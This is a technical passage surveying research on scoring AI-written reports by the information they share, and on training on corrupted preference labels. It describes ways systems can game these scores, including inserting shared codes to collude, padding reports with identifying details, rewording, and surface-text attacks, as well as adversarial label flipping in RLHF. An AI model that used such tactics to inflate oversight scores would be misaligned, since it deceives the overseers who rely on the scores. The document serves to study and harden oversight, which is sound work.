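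*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the ln N limit for an evaluator that has only samples from both distributions, and proposes replacing KL with W1. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, a fixed critic with a slope of at most 1 gives a W1 certificate with a margin of D · √(ln(1/δ)/N). For D = 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.055, the same as for TV.

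### Certifying shared information

An overseer without correct answers can ask how much two reports on the same source have in common. The *f-mutual information* of reports X and Y is

I_f(X; Y) = D_f(P_XY ‖ P_X ⊗ P_Y),

where P_XY is the distribution of actual pairs and P_X ⊗ P_Y is the distribution of pairs whose members come from unrelated sources. It is zero when the reports are independent. KL gives Shannon's mutual information, and TV gives TV mutual information. Both obey the data-processing inequality, which *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) gives as the reason for paying reporters by such measures.

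For example, suppose two reviewers each approve half of all programs and agree on 80% of them. If their verdicts were independent, they would agree on 50%. The mutual information between their verdicts is 0.3 using total variation (TV), 0.19 nats using KL divergence, and 0.05 using squared Hellinger distance (H²).

If the two reports always match and take M equally likely values, the f-mutual information is

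(1/M) f(M) + (1 − 1/M) f(0).

The divergence between the actual distribution and the unrelated one is ln M for KL and 1 − 1/M for TV. Each of the M matching pairs has probability 1/M in the actual distribution and 1/M² in the unrelated one, so the sum of √(pq) is M · M^(−3/2) = 1/√M, and H² is 1 − 1/√M.

Robertson and Koyejo use these values in their Theorem 3.3, which extends a second proof by McAllester and Stratos. The theorem covers any procedure that certifies f-mutual information from N pairs of reports, with confidence 1 − δ for all distributions, using only the pattern of repeats in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the value it certifies doesn't exceed the formula above with M = 2kN². The number k can be chosen freely, and a smaller k gives a lower ceiling but a weaker probability guarantee.

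The construction sorts all pairs by probability. It keeps the kN² most likely pairs as they are, spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² pairs, and assigns zero probability to the rest. Each altered pair has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), both before and after the change, so the chance that any of them occurs twice among N records is at most 1/(2k) under either distribution. As long as none repeats, the two distributions produce the same pattern of counts. The altered distribution has at most 2kN² possible pairs, which limits its f-mutual information, and a valid certificate cannot exceed that limit.

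The published proof has a gap because the procedure may also detect that two different pairs share one report, and moving probability among rare pairs can change how often that happens. A simpler construction avoids this problem by drawing M pairs at random from the true distribution and letting the altered distribution pick uniformly among those draws. If no draw is picked twice, N picks are distributed exactly like N fresh records. The probability that any draw is picked twice is at most N²/(2M), or 1/(4k). This argument covers any procedure, including one that uses the reports.

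For 1,000 pairs and k = 10, M is 20 million. The ceilings are 16.8 nats for KL, 0.9998 for H² and 0.99999995 for TV.

### What the TV ceiling leaves open

Theorem 3.3 sets a ceiling on the TV value a procedure can certify, but it doesn't guarantee that any procedure can get near that ceiling. Even a procedure that always outputs zero satisfies the theorem. Robertson and Koyejo describe TV as keeping "polynomial guarantees" under attack because the ceiling quickly approaches 1 as N grows, but a ceiling of 0.99999995 excludes almost nothing, since TV can't exceed 1 anyway.

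The true limit can be far lower. Suppose no text occurs twice in 1,000 pairs of reports. Two systems would produce this pattern if they accurately described a huge variety of documents, or if they independently wrote unique nonsense. The TV mutual information is close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A procedure that uses only the pattern of repeats can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't certify a value above 0, except with probability close to δ.

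The certificate has to come from a critic that takes the reports as input, as Robertson and Koyejo's does. If the evaluator fixes this critic in advance, its estimate converges at the rate 1/√N, and the 0.495 in the earlier example is a valid certificate for TV. This guarantee holds because the critic's outputs are bounded, and it does not depend on Theorem 3.3. The same critic also gives a small lower bound on KL, since a TV of at least 0.495 implies a KL of at least 0.28 nats. The ln N limit rules out only large lower bounds on KL.

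Large differences are also hard to establish with TV. If two reports identify the same document among 100 equally likely ones, their TV mutual information is 0.99, and if they identify it among a million, it is 0.999999. The corresponding KL values are 4.6 and 13.8 nats. By the argument behind the table's last column, certifying a TV of 0.999999 takes at least a million records, about as many as certifying 13.8 nats of KL. Large differences all have TV values just below 1, and an evaluator with 1,000 records can't tell those values apart. TV is therefore adequate for establishing that two reports share a substantial amount of information, but not for ranking very detailed reports.

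### Scores that are correct on average

A certificate may fall well below the true value. An evaluator who pays or trains systems by their scores might prefer a score whose average equals the true f-mutual information, because the data-processing inequality would then apply to the average score. No such score exists for Shannon's mutual information with any fixed number of reports.

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) covers every measure that is zero for independent reports and obeys the data-processing inequality for both reporters. For yes-or-no reports, three or fewer pairs allow an estimate whose average exactly equals the measure only if the measure is always zero. With four or five pairs, the only other measure that can be estimated this way, up to scaling, is the squared determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For the two reviewers,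 this is (0.4 · 0.4 − 0.1 · 0.1)² = 0.0225.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to reports with n possible values, which need at least 2n pairs, so five-star ratings need at least ten. If one reporter gives stars and the other only says yes or no, the first reporter's average score is always zero. Free text has too many possible values for any realistic number of pairs to be enough.

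These theorems also apply to the fixed critic. An evaluator can estimate its score without bias from two pairs, by comparing the critic's answers on a real pair and a mixed one. The score is zero for independent reports, so by Kong's theorem it can't satisfy the data-processing inequality. For some reports, a system can therefore raise its score by rewording them, without adding information. Its average score still can't exceed the TV mutual information of the original reports, so rewording can raise the average by at most the difference between that mutual information and the original average score.

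## Scoring AI-written reports by the information they share

Robertson and Koyejo ask a language model whether two reports describe the same source, and use its answers to estimate how much information the reports share. This helps an overseer who has no correct summaries to compare AI-written ones with. The overseer could also ask another language model which of two summaries is better, but confident or elaborate writing can mislead a model making that judgment.

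### From yes-or-no answers to a score

The overseer needs reports from at least two systems. An actual pair consists of two reports on the same document, and a mixed pair consists of two reports on different documents. The critic sees both texts but not the documents, and says whether they have the same source. The score is

true positive rate + true negative rate − 1,

where the true positive rate is the share of actual pairs the critic accepts and the true negative rate is the share of mixed pairs it rejects. Rates of 85% and 90% give 0.75. A critic that guesses at random scores 0, and so does one that always says yes. This is the certificate formula from the previous section applied to pairs of reports, so apart from sampling error the score is a lower bound on their TV mutual information.

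Robertson and Koyejo prompt the critic to look for specific details, facts or names that reports on different sources would be unlikely to share. The prompt lists three labels, ranging from clear evidence of a common source to no evidence, and does not mention quality.

To score a report, the overseer compares it with one report on the same document and one on a different document. The report gets 1 if the critic classifies the first pair as matching and the second as not matching, 0 if it classifies both pairs the same way, and −1 if it gets both wrong. A review such as "interesting idea, but the experiments are limited" fits almost any paper, so it will usually get 0.

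A yes-or-no answer is enough for TV because the best critic says yes whenever two reports are more likely to occur as an actual pair than as a mixed pair. Its answer is the same whether the ratio of those probabilities, r, is 2 or 2 million. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, notes that TV is the only f-divergence, up to scaling, with a bounded yes-or-no critic. For KL, the best critic outputs 1 + log r, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. It therefore has to estimate r itself, and a few extreme estimates can dominate the average.

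### Why distorting a report can't raise the true value

In the earlier example, two reviewers each approve half of all programs and agree on 80% of them. Suppose the first reviewer alters their verdicts before submitting them. The table shows the TV mutual information and the score from a fixed critic that outputs "same program" whenever the verdicts agree.

| What the first reviewer submits | TV mutual information | Score from the fixed critic |
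|---|---|---|
| Honest verdicts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A coin flip in place of one verdict in five | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Approval every time | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of every verdict | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The data-processing inequality implies that no alteration can raise the TV mutual information above 0.30. The TV mutual information is the best critic's score. For any critic that works on the altered verdicts, a second critic could take the honest verdicts, make the same alterations itself, and then answer as the first would. Both would have the same true positive and true negative rates, so the best critic for honest verdicts does at least as well as any critic for altered ones.

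Reversing every verdict loses no information, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses a similar example to compare a fixed critic with a re-optimised one. If the overseer chooses the critic for honest reports and keeps it fixed, reversing the verdicts lowers the score. If the overseer re-optimises the critic for the reversed verdicts, the critic learns that disagreement indicates a common program, and the score returns to 0.30. The paper proves that if distortion can't raise the best critic's score, then no distorted reports, under any critic, can score higher than honest reports under the critic that is best for them. An overseer who wants words to keep their usual meaning therefore has a reason to keep the critic fixed.

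### Where the argument fails

The inequality assumes that a system changes its report using only what the report already contains, but the system usually still has the document. An honest three-sentence summary leaves out most of the document, so adding names, dates and minor figures can raise the information the summary shares with other detailed reports while making it less useful. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover such deliberate overlap, and they didn't test it.

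Two systems can also inflate their scores together. Suppose both compute the same code from each document and add it to their reports, with different codes for different documents. A critic that detects the codes can identify every actual pair, and the TV mutual information is close to 1 even if the rest of each report is nonsense. Adding one fixed string to every report adds no information, though it may cause the critic to make errors.

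Shared information can also be false, so two systems with the same misconception about a document can score as well as two that understood it.

Finally, the critic makes errors. Xu and colleagues bound how much a system can gain from these errors. Let γ be the largest gap between the average score and the true shared information, over the original reports and every distortion under consideration. Then

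average score after distortion ≤ average score before + 2γ.

The distorted reports' score exceeds their information by at most γ. Distortion can't increase the information in the reports, and the original reports' information exceeds their score by at most γ. Distortion could therefore raise the average score by up to 2γ, or 0.2 if γ is 0.1. Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong, because γ has to cover manipulated texts unlike any the critic handles well.

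For a fixed yes-or-no critic, whose average score never exceeds the true TV mutual information, only the error on the original reports matters.

Scores based on a language model's log-probabilities can lack this protection. A common score is the log-probability of the second report given the first, minus the log-probability of the second report alone. If both reports use an unusual format that the model predicts poorly, the first report can raise this score even if it contains no information about the document. Xu and colleagues note that earlier work found it important to standardise writing style before using such scores.

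### Thirty ways to write a report

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten datasets: two of translations, seven of summaries, and one of peer reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about 30 versions of each report under different instructions. The good-faith instructions were to be accurate or to present the same content in another style. The problematic ones were to distort the content, for example by changing figures or hinting at a conspiracy, or to make minimal effort, for example by writing three bullet points of at most five words.

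GPT-4o-mini also served as the TV critic and, with a different prompt, as a judge of which report was better. Two other methods used log-probabilities from the larger Llama 3.3 70B. One, a KL-type estimate, computes Shannon's mutual information as a difference of two entropies. The other, an earlier method called GPPM, scores how well one report helps a model predict another.

The main measure was Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of good-faith and problematic reports divided by their standard deviation. Over the ten datasets, d averaged 5.3 for the TV critic, 2.4 for GPPM and 2.0 for the KL-type estimate. It averaged 3.5 for a judge that could see the source and 0.3 for one that couldn't. On the peer reviews, the judge without the source rated the problematic reports higher. Robertson and Koyejo had predicted that detection would get steadily worse as reports became shorter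 relative to their sources, but it worked best when the source was about ten times as long as the report.

These values of d come from averages over many reports. Ranking individual pairs is a harder test for the score. Robertson and Koyejo measured this by *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. A positive case was a pair of faithful reports, and a negative case paired a faithful report with a problematic one. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 negative cases tend to score higher than positive ones.

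The TV critic's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 on the translations and summaries. Its AUC of 0.70 on literary translations was slightly lower than the other methods' AUCs. On peer reviews its AUC was 0.54, while the other methods were below 0.5.

Peer reviews seem hard to score partly because the critic's question is too easy. A review that misstates a paper's results is still recognisably about that paper. Faithful reviews scored 0.901, reviews with altered results 0.893 and low-effort reviews 0.894, while reviews written by people scored only 0.818. Similarly, news summaries that hinted at a conspiracy scored 0.62, close to the 0.64 for summaries written by people.

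Averaging scores over more documents helps only in some cases. In the 2025 paper, Robertson averaged each simulated system's TV scores over all documents and measured how well the averages separated faithful systems from problematic ones. The AUC was 0.97 for summaries of medical papers but 0.65 for peer reviews. A critic based on Llama 3 70B ranked the systems much as GPT-4o-mini did, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

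### Attacks on the surface of the text

Robertson and Koyejo then made surface changes to reports from one dataset, which were summaries of Reddit stories about personal mishaps. They changed the case of every fifth character, standardised the format while adding tags containing short codes, appended a row of X's, or inserted short codes at regular intervals. The table shows the AUC of each method.

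| Method | No attack | Changed case | Format and tags | Row of X's | Inserted codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV critic | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| KL-type estimate | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPPM | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Judge that sees the source | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Judge without the source | – | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The TV critic did best under every attack. But the attacks lowered its AUC by 0.04 on average, the same drop as for the judge that saw the source, so its lead over that judge stayed about the same. The AUC of the KL-type estimate fell by 0.10.

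The attacks reduced d by an average of 1.48 for the TV critic, 2.05 for the KL-type estimate, and only 0.19 for GPPM, so the effect sizes don't consistently show TV resisting attacks and log-probability methods failing. TV's d remained the largest because it started at about 7. Robertson and Koyejo see the order of TV and the KL-type estimate as support for their Theorem 3.3, but the theorem sets an upper limit on certificates and doesn't predict how well attacked scores will rank reports.

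The TV scores themselves rose under all four attacks, by 0.03 to 0.11. Changing letter case adds no information, so the 0.07 increase under that attack must come from critic error.

The comparison between TV and the log-probability methods is also confounded, because the TV critic used a different language model from the log-probability methods. The TV critic and the judge shared a model, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the question. Even there, the TV critic wasn't always better. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the judge that saw the source had a larger d than the critic on literary translations (3.5 against 3.1) and medical summaries (8.1 against 6.5). The order was the same when Robertson and Koyejo used Llama 3.3 70B in both roles on 30 of the translations (4.7 against 1.9) and 100 of the summaries (9.7 against 6.7).

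### Changing the measure and the estimator separately

Xu and colleagues designed their study to separate some of these factors. They score a report against a trusted reference, such as another person's review of the same paper, and vary both the measure (KL or TV) and how they estimate it. A direct estimate puts an estimate of the ratio r into the formula for KL or TV. A critic estimate compares the critic's output on the matching reference with its output on unrelated ones.

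They combined these choices with three sources of predictions: token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word) from Llama 3.1 8B, answers from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 about whole reports, and its answers about single statements. This gave twelve designs, which they compared with human ratings on four datasets, two of peer reviews, one of summaries and one of medical answers. The table gives the average rank correlation over the four datasets.

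| Source of predictions | KL, direct | KL, critic | TV, direct | TV, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Answers about whole reports | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Answers about statements | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.22 | 0.28 |

TV with a critic is the best choice for statements, but KL is better for whole reports and for token probabilities. Direct TV estimates from Claude's answers correlated negatively with human ratings in seven of eight cases. Four language models that judged quality directly had average correlations between 0.42 and 0.48, well above those of any of the twelve designs.

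Direct TV fails, probably because its formula ignores whether a report supports or contradicts the reference. Claude rated how strongly a report supported the reference on a seven-point scale, which Xu and colleagues converted to values of r from 1/8 to 8. One version of the direct TV score is ½|1 − 1/r|. Because of the absolute value, a report with r = 1/8, which seems to contradict the reference, gets 3.5, while one with r = 8 gets only 0.44. With exact ratios, the average over many pairs would still be correct because actual pairs rarely have such a low r, but when the ratings are rough, the errors can dominate.

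### Manipulated and degraded reports

Testing all twelve designs against manipulation would have cost too much, so Xu and colleagues tested only the design that did best for each source of predictions. For whole reports, they chose Robertson and Koyejo's TV critic, although KL had a higher average correlation. They ran two kinds of test on up to seven datasets. A manipulation, such as rephrasing, adding empty sentences or making every claim more extreme, should not raise the score. A degradation, such as deleting every other sentence, cutting the report to a tenth of its length or reversing its verdict, should lower it.

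| Design | Language model | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 | Degradations missed, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV critic, whole reports | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 15 |
| TV critic, statements | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| KL, direct, token probabilities | Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 5 |
| Direct judges of quality | Four models | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |

Zero failures is weaker evidence for the whole-report scores than for the statement-level scores, because only a statistically significant increase counted as a failure and the whole-report scores were noisy. Adding empty sentences to news summaries raised the whole-report TV score by 0.12 standard deviations, which passed because the margin of error was 0.13. The KL score failed on a smaller increase, 0.07 when ICLR reviews were rephrased, because its margin was 0.05. The statement-level scores had margins much closer to the KL score's, and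 most of their changes were zero or negative.

The whole-report critic misses many degradations because a degraded report can still identify its source, even when cut to a tenth of its length. It struggles with peer reviews for the same reason. In medical question answering, cutting reports to a tenth of their length raised the score by 0.34 standard deviations. Reversing the verdict of ICLR reviews had no detectable effect on the score.

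The statement-level design makes the question harder by having Claude split the reference into single claims and judge whether the report supports each one. If the report supports seven of ten claims in the matching reference and one of ten in an unrelated reference, it scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Deleting half the report might lower this to 0.3, even though the source remains obvious. The average score is still a lower bound on the TV mutual information, because splitting a reference into claims can't add information about the report. All three degradations this design missed were reports written from a small part of the source, such as a news article's opening paragraph. In several datasets, the direct judges rated these reports higher than the originals.

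Xu and colleagues didn't compare KL and TV with everything else equal in these tests. The KL design used a different language model, token probabilities and a direct estimate, and they didn't test a KL design with a critic. The study isolates the effect of the question more clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of 30 manipulation tests as a judge of quality and none as a critic. Comparing the matching reference with unrelated ones probably helps too, because empty sentences that make a report seem to fit any reference raise both terms and cancel out. The evidence therefore supports using a bounded yes-or-no critic more than it supports using TV, and the negative correlations show that a TV score without such a critic can be worse than having no score.

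### Scoring a system against its own reruns

Both experiments need a second report or a reference. In the 2026 paper, Robertson instead reruns the same system. The overseer groups possible reports under a limited number of labels, such as star ratings, and notes the label of one report. They then rerun the system on the same document until that label recurs, which takes a runs, and on new documents until it recurs, which takes b runs. The score is

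(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(b − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(a − 1)),

where a sum is zero if its run count is 1. Its average is exactly Shannon's mutual information between the document and the label. This doesn't contradict the result that no such score exists for a fixed number of reports, because the number of runs here is random. With five labels it is at most 11 on average, but free text would need far more unless the overseer merged reports into a few labels. KL is therefore usable when the overseer can rerun a system freely and the runs are independent. But the score measures only consistency, so a system that gives every document the opposite of its honest rating would lose nothing.

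### Training a model on the score

Robertson and Koyejo wrote their manipulations in advance, as did Xu and colleagues. Neither group trained a model to raise its score, although training would search for whatever manipulations work. Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches in this way.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a model on a related score, which uses log-probabilities rather than a TV critic to measure how much one system's answer helps a small language model predict the others' answers. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer the high-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Training on the verdicts of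 a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

This is encouraging for log-probability scores, but the test was fairly easy. The pairs were prepared before training began, so the model couldn't find a weakness in the scorer and exploit it over repeated rounds. Only one of the four systems that supplied answers was told to deceive. The theory behind the method also doesn't cover systems that collude.

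Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the scorer, because the model keeps producing new text for it to score. *MaxIM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a summariser, rewarding each summary by how much it raises a critic's log-likelihood for the correct information. The critic is first trained on good, vague and fabricated summaries, which should reduce its error on bad text, and is then kept fixed while the summariser trains. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also trains models on agreement-based signals, without using correct answers.

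No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with the yes-or-no TV score as its reward. Because the score cannot exceed 1, no single report could earn an enormous reward, but training could still favour reports full of identifying details. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this kind of deliberate overlap.

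## Training on preference labels that may be corrupted

Developers often train chatbots on labels that say which of two answers is better. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, is that every answer has a reward r and that raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

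The difference in rewards is the *margin*, z. A margin of 0 means an even split, and a margin of 6.9 means raters choose *a* 99.9% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the labels with the log loss, which amounts to minimising KL between labels and predictions. A policy then trains on the fitted rewards, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the reward model. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, explain why this works: for the best policy π under that penalty, r(a) equals β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The margin becomes

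z = β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π_ref(b)),

so the developer can train the policy directly on the labels. With β = 0.1, making a ten times as likely and b a tenth as likely gives a margin of 0.46, or a predicted 61% preference for a. False labels enter both methods through the same log loss.

### What one flipped label does

Suppose the model gives answer a a 99.9% chance of winning, but the label is b. Let q be the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer, here 0.001. For each measure, the loss is the label's divergence from the prediction, with the label treated as a certain outcome. W1 equals TV when the two labels are one point apart. The table also includes squared error, which a method described below uses. The "push" is how fast the loss changes with the margin, and it determines how strongly the label moves the model. The last column is the prediction that minimises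 the average loss when 70% of raters choose a.

| Loss | Formula | Loss at q = 0.001 | Push at q = 0.001 | Best prediction for a 70% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (KL) | −ln q | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − √q | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.84 |
| Squared error | (1 − q)² | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.70 |
| Absolute (TV) | 1 − q | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1 |

A label like this one moves the model about a thousandth as much under the absolute loss as under the log loss. That helps if the label is forged, but it also means the model learns almost nothing if the label comes from the one expert who noticed that a fluent answer contains dangerous advice.

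The absolute loss also discards the strength of a preference. If 70% of labels favor one response, the TV between the labels and the predicted probability p is smallest at p = 0.7. But averaging the absolute loss over individual labels gives 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is smallest at p = 1. Nishimori and colleagues prove that getting the order of the rewards right is enough for the trained policy to improve on the reference policy. Still, a policy trained this way may move as far for a 51% majority as for a 99% one.

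Small gradients also make training harder, because a network that starts out confidently wrong about an honest label gets little correction. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that losses of this type usually underfit, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still describes the absolute loss as difficult to optimise.

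### Why uniform flips do little harm

A loss is *symmetric* if its values for the two possible labels always add up to a constant K. The absolute loss is symmetric because (1 − p) + p = 1. The log loss isn't, because its two values add up to 1.4 at p = 0.5 and to 6.9 at p = 0.999.

Now let every label flip with probability η, whatever the pair. If a model's average loss on honest labels is R, its average loss on the flipped data is

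(1 − η)R + η(K − R) = ηK + (1 − 2η)R.

For η below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the model with the lowest loss on the flipped data also has the lowest R. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves this for any number of classes. The result holds for every family of models, and the developer doesn't need to know η. But the differences in loss between models are multiplied by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.4 they are a fifth of their original size, and detecting them takes roughly 25 times as many labels.

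The proof requires a symmetric loss but not a bounded one. The *unhinged loss*, 1 − z, is symmetric because (1 − z) + (1 + z) = 2, but it is unbounded, and its gradient with respect to z has the same magnitude for every label. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) constructs a family of symmetric losses that runs from the unhinged loss to the absolute loss.

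The log loss is also less fragile here than its reputation suggests. If a model can fit each pair separately and 20% of labels are flipped uniformly at random, it predicts 0.74 where the true preference is 0.9, which still favours the right answer. Symmetric losses do better when the model is too simple to fit each pair separately.

In real data, the flip rate varies between pairs. If it never exceeds η_max, Ghosh and colleagues bound the fitted model's honest loss by ρ/(1 − 2η_max), where ρ is the lowest honest loss that any model achieves. Honest raters disagree, so ρ isn't close to zero. With ρ = 0.2 and η_max = 0.3, the bound is 0.5, which a model could achieve by guessing at random.

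Nishimori and colleagues argue that symmetric losses also handle one-sided flips, since swapping the two answers swaps the label. This seems right for a rater who favours whichever answer comes first, provided the order is random. The argument doesn't cover their example of a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's. Suppose careful raters would choose GPT-4's answer to some question 40% of the time, and 40% of the labels against GPT-4 get flipped. GPT-4 then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the comparisons, and no loss function can recover the careful raters' preference for GPT-3's answer from these labels.

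### How targeting defeats a robust loss

An adversary can do far more damage by concentrating the flips on one topic. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 1,500 concern whether a coding agent should admit that a test failed, and honest raters always prefer the admission. An adversary who can flip 1% of all labels can reverse 1,000 of those 1,500, a flip rate of 67% within the topic. The dataset as a whole moves by at most 0.01 in TV, but the proof above no longer applies at that flip rate.

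A model that can treat the topic separately would predict a preference for admitting failure of 0.33 under the log loss, 0.2 under Hellinger and 0 under the absolute loss. The absolute loss has the best guarantee against uniform flips, but it gives the worst result here because it makes the model predict the majority label with certainty, even when the majority is forged. The adversary needs only 751 flips to forge that majority.

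The absolute loss could still help if the model had already learned from other topics that raters value honesty. The model would then start with a confident prediction that the forged labels would barely change, though 1,000 honest labels recording a real exception would barely change it either.

### Guarantees when an adversary controls a share of the pairs

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who reads the whole dataset and can then change the answers and labels in up to a fraction ε of the records. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

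Their method fits the weights by *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which fits the model, drops the fraction ε of records with the lowest likelihood under the model, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving. When the data cover some answers poorly, the method also keeps a set of plausible reward functions and searches for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. This *pessimism* stops the policy from exploiting rewards that the data barely constrain.

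The resulting policy can be worse than a good one by an amount that depends on coverage, meaning which combinations of features appear in the data. The last column omits all other factors.

| Coverage | Growth of the shortfall | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs vary in every direction of the features | ε · e^√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.09 |
| The pairs vary wherever the target policy does (relative condition number) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
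| A different condition on the target policy's average features (generalised coverage ratio) | √ε | 0.10 |

The example of the failed tests shows why coverage matters. Suppose each topic has one feature, and ξ is the smallest share of the data that any topic has. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) prove an error of order ε/ξ when the adversary changes only labels. In the example, ε/ξ is 0.01/0.015 = 0.67, which equals the share of the topic that the adversary can flip. The corresponding theorem from Mandal and colleagues requires ξ to be at least 5ε. At 1% corruption, every topic would need at least 5% of the data, so there could be at most 20 topics.

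Trimming also fails in this example. The first fit gives the honest labels a probability of 0.33 and the forged ones 0.67, so trimming removes the 500 honest labels first. If it removed the 1,000 forged labels instead, the model would fit the remaining data just as well, and the likelihood gives no reason to prefer removing them.

Without uniform coverage, Zhou, Wu and Orabona get an error of order √ε. A simple attack explains the square root. If an adversary reverses every label in a topic that makes up 1% of the data, the error is full-sized on 1% of the pairs, so the root mean square error is √0.01 = 0.1. Their bound for DPO, which has no pessimism step, requires data that cover every policy the developer might end up with, not just a good one.

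All these bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. When two responses differ in reward by a margin of 5, raters prefer the better one 99.3% of the time, and flipping 1% of the labels lowers the fitted margin to 4.1. The same flips hardly affect a margin near zero. Zhou, Wu and Orabona point out that an earlier proof by Mandal and colleagues mistakenly omitted this factor. The July 2026 version includes an exponential factor.

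Correcting preference labels for random errors can amplify deliberate ones. Some developers flip labels at random to protect raters' privacy, then undo the effect on average by scaling the labels up by 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 25%, the scaling doubles every label's influence. If an adversary tampers with the labels after the random flipping, the scaling doubles the influence of the forged labels too. Zhou, Wu and Orabona find the same factor of 1/(1 − 2η) in their bound.

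*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption of a simple reward. It replaces the log loss in a variant of DPO with squared error on the probability, which never exceeds 1. The paper proves an error bound of order √ε for general models, including neural networks, when the data cover a good policy. Its adversary is weaker, though, because it controls only a random subset of the labels. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R. For R = 5 that factor is about 22,000, so at 1% corruption the bound shows how the error scales with ε but is too large to limit the actual error.

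Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the theory to several agents with different preferences. They again find nearly linear growth in ε under uniform coverage and √ε growth under a weaker condition. Computing their target equilibrium is intractable, so they also give a faster algorithm for a looser equilibrium.

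*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers labels that arrive one at a time during training, with at most C flips in total. Its method gives less weight to a comparison whose features the earlier data cover poorly, and it fixes the weight before seeing the label. The damage then grows in proportion to C, at a higher rate if the developer cares about rare failures. For average reward over the worst 10% of outcomes, the corruption term in the bound is 10 times as large, while the term for ordinary sampling error is only about 3 times as large.

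In simulations with 6,000 comparisons and 20 flipped labels, the total loss of reward relative to the best policy was about 3,600 with the weights and 6,000 without them. A method with no protection sometimes lost less than either. But once the adversary flipped 60 labels, the unprotected method's range for the true reward was wrong in every trial where it also had to learn how the environment behaved.

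### Training for the worst case within a ball

*Distributionally robust* versions of DPO train the policy for the worst case among all distributions within a set distance of the observed data, as measured by a divergence. The choice of divergence determines what that worst case can look like.

| Ball | What the worst case can contain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL | The observed records with different weights | Records with a high loss, including forged ones, count for more |
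| TV | A fixed share of the weight moved to any allowed records | Training concentrates on the very worst cases |
| Wasserstein | Records altered slightly, or a few altered a lot | The result depends on the distance between texts |
| Chi-squared, around each label's probability | The same pairs with different preference rates | The policy learns less from divided votes |

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines versions of direct preference optimization for KL and Wasserstein balls. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a TV ball to prepare for a different mix of prompts. *TPO* (2026) uses TV for the weights of different groups, which have no natural distance between them, and separate Wasserstein balls for prompts and preferences within each group. According to the survey *Mathematical Programming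 in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the choice of ball, and not only its radius, "defines the protected shift".

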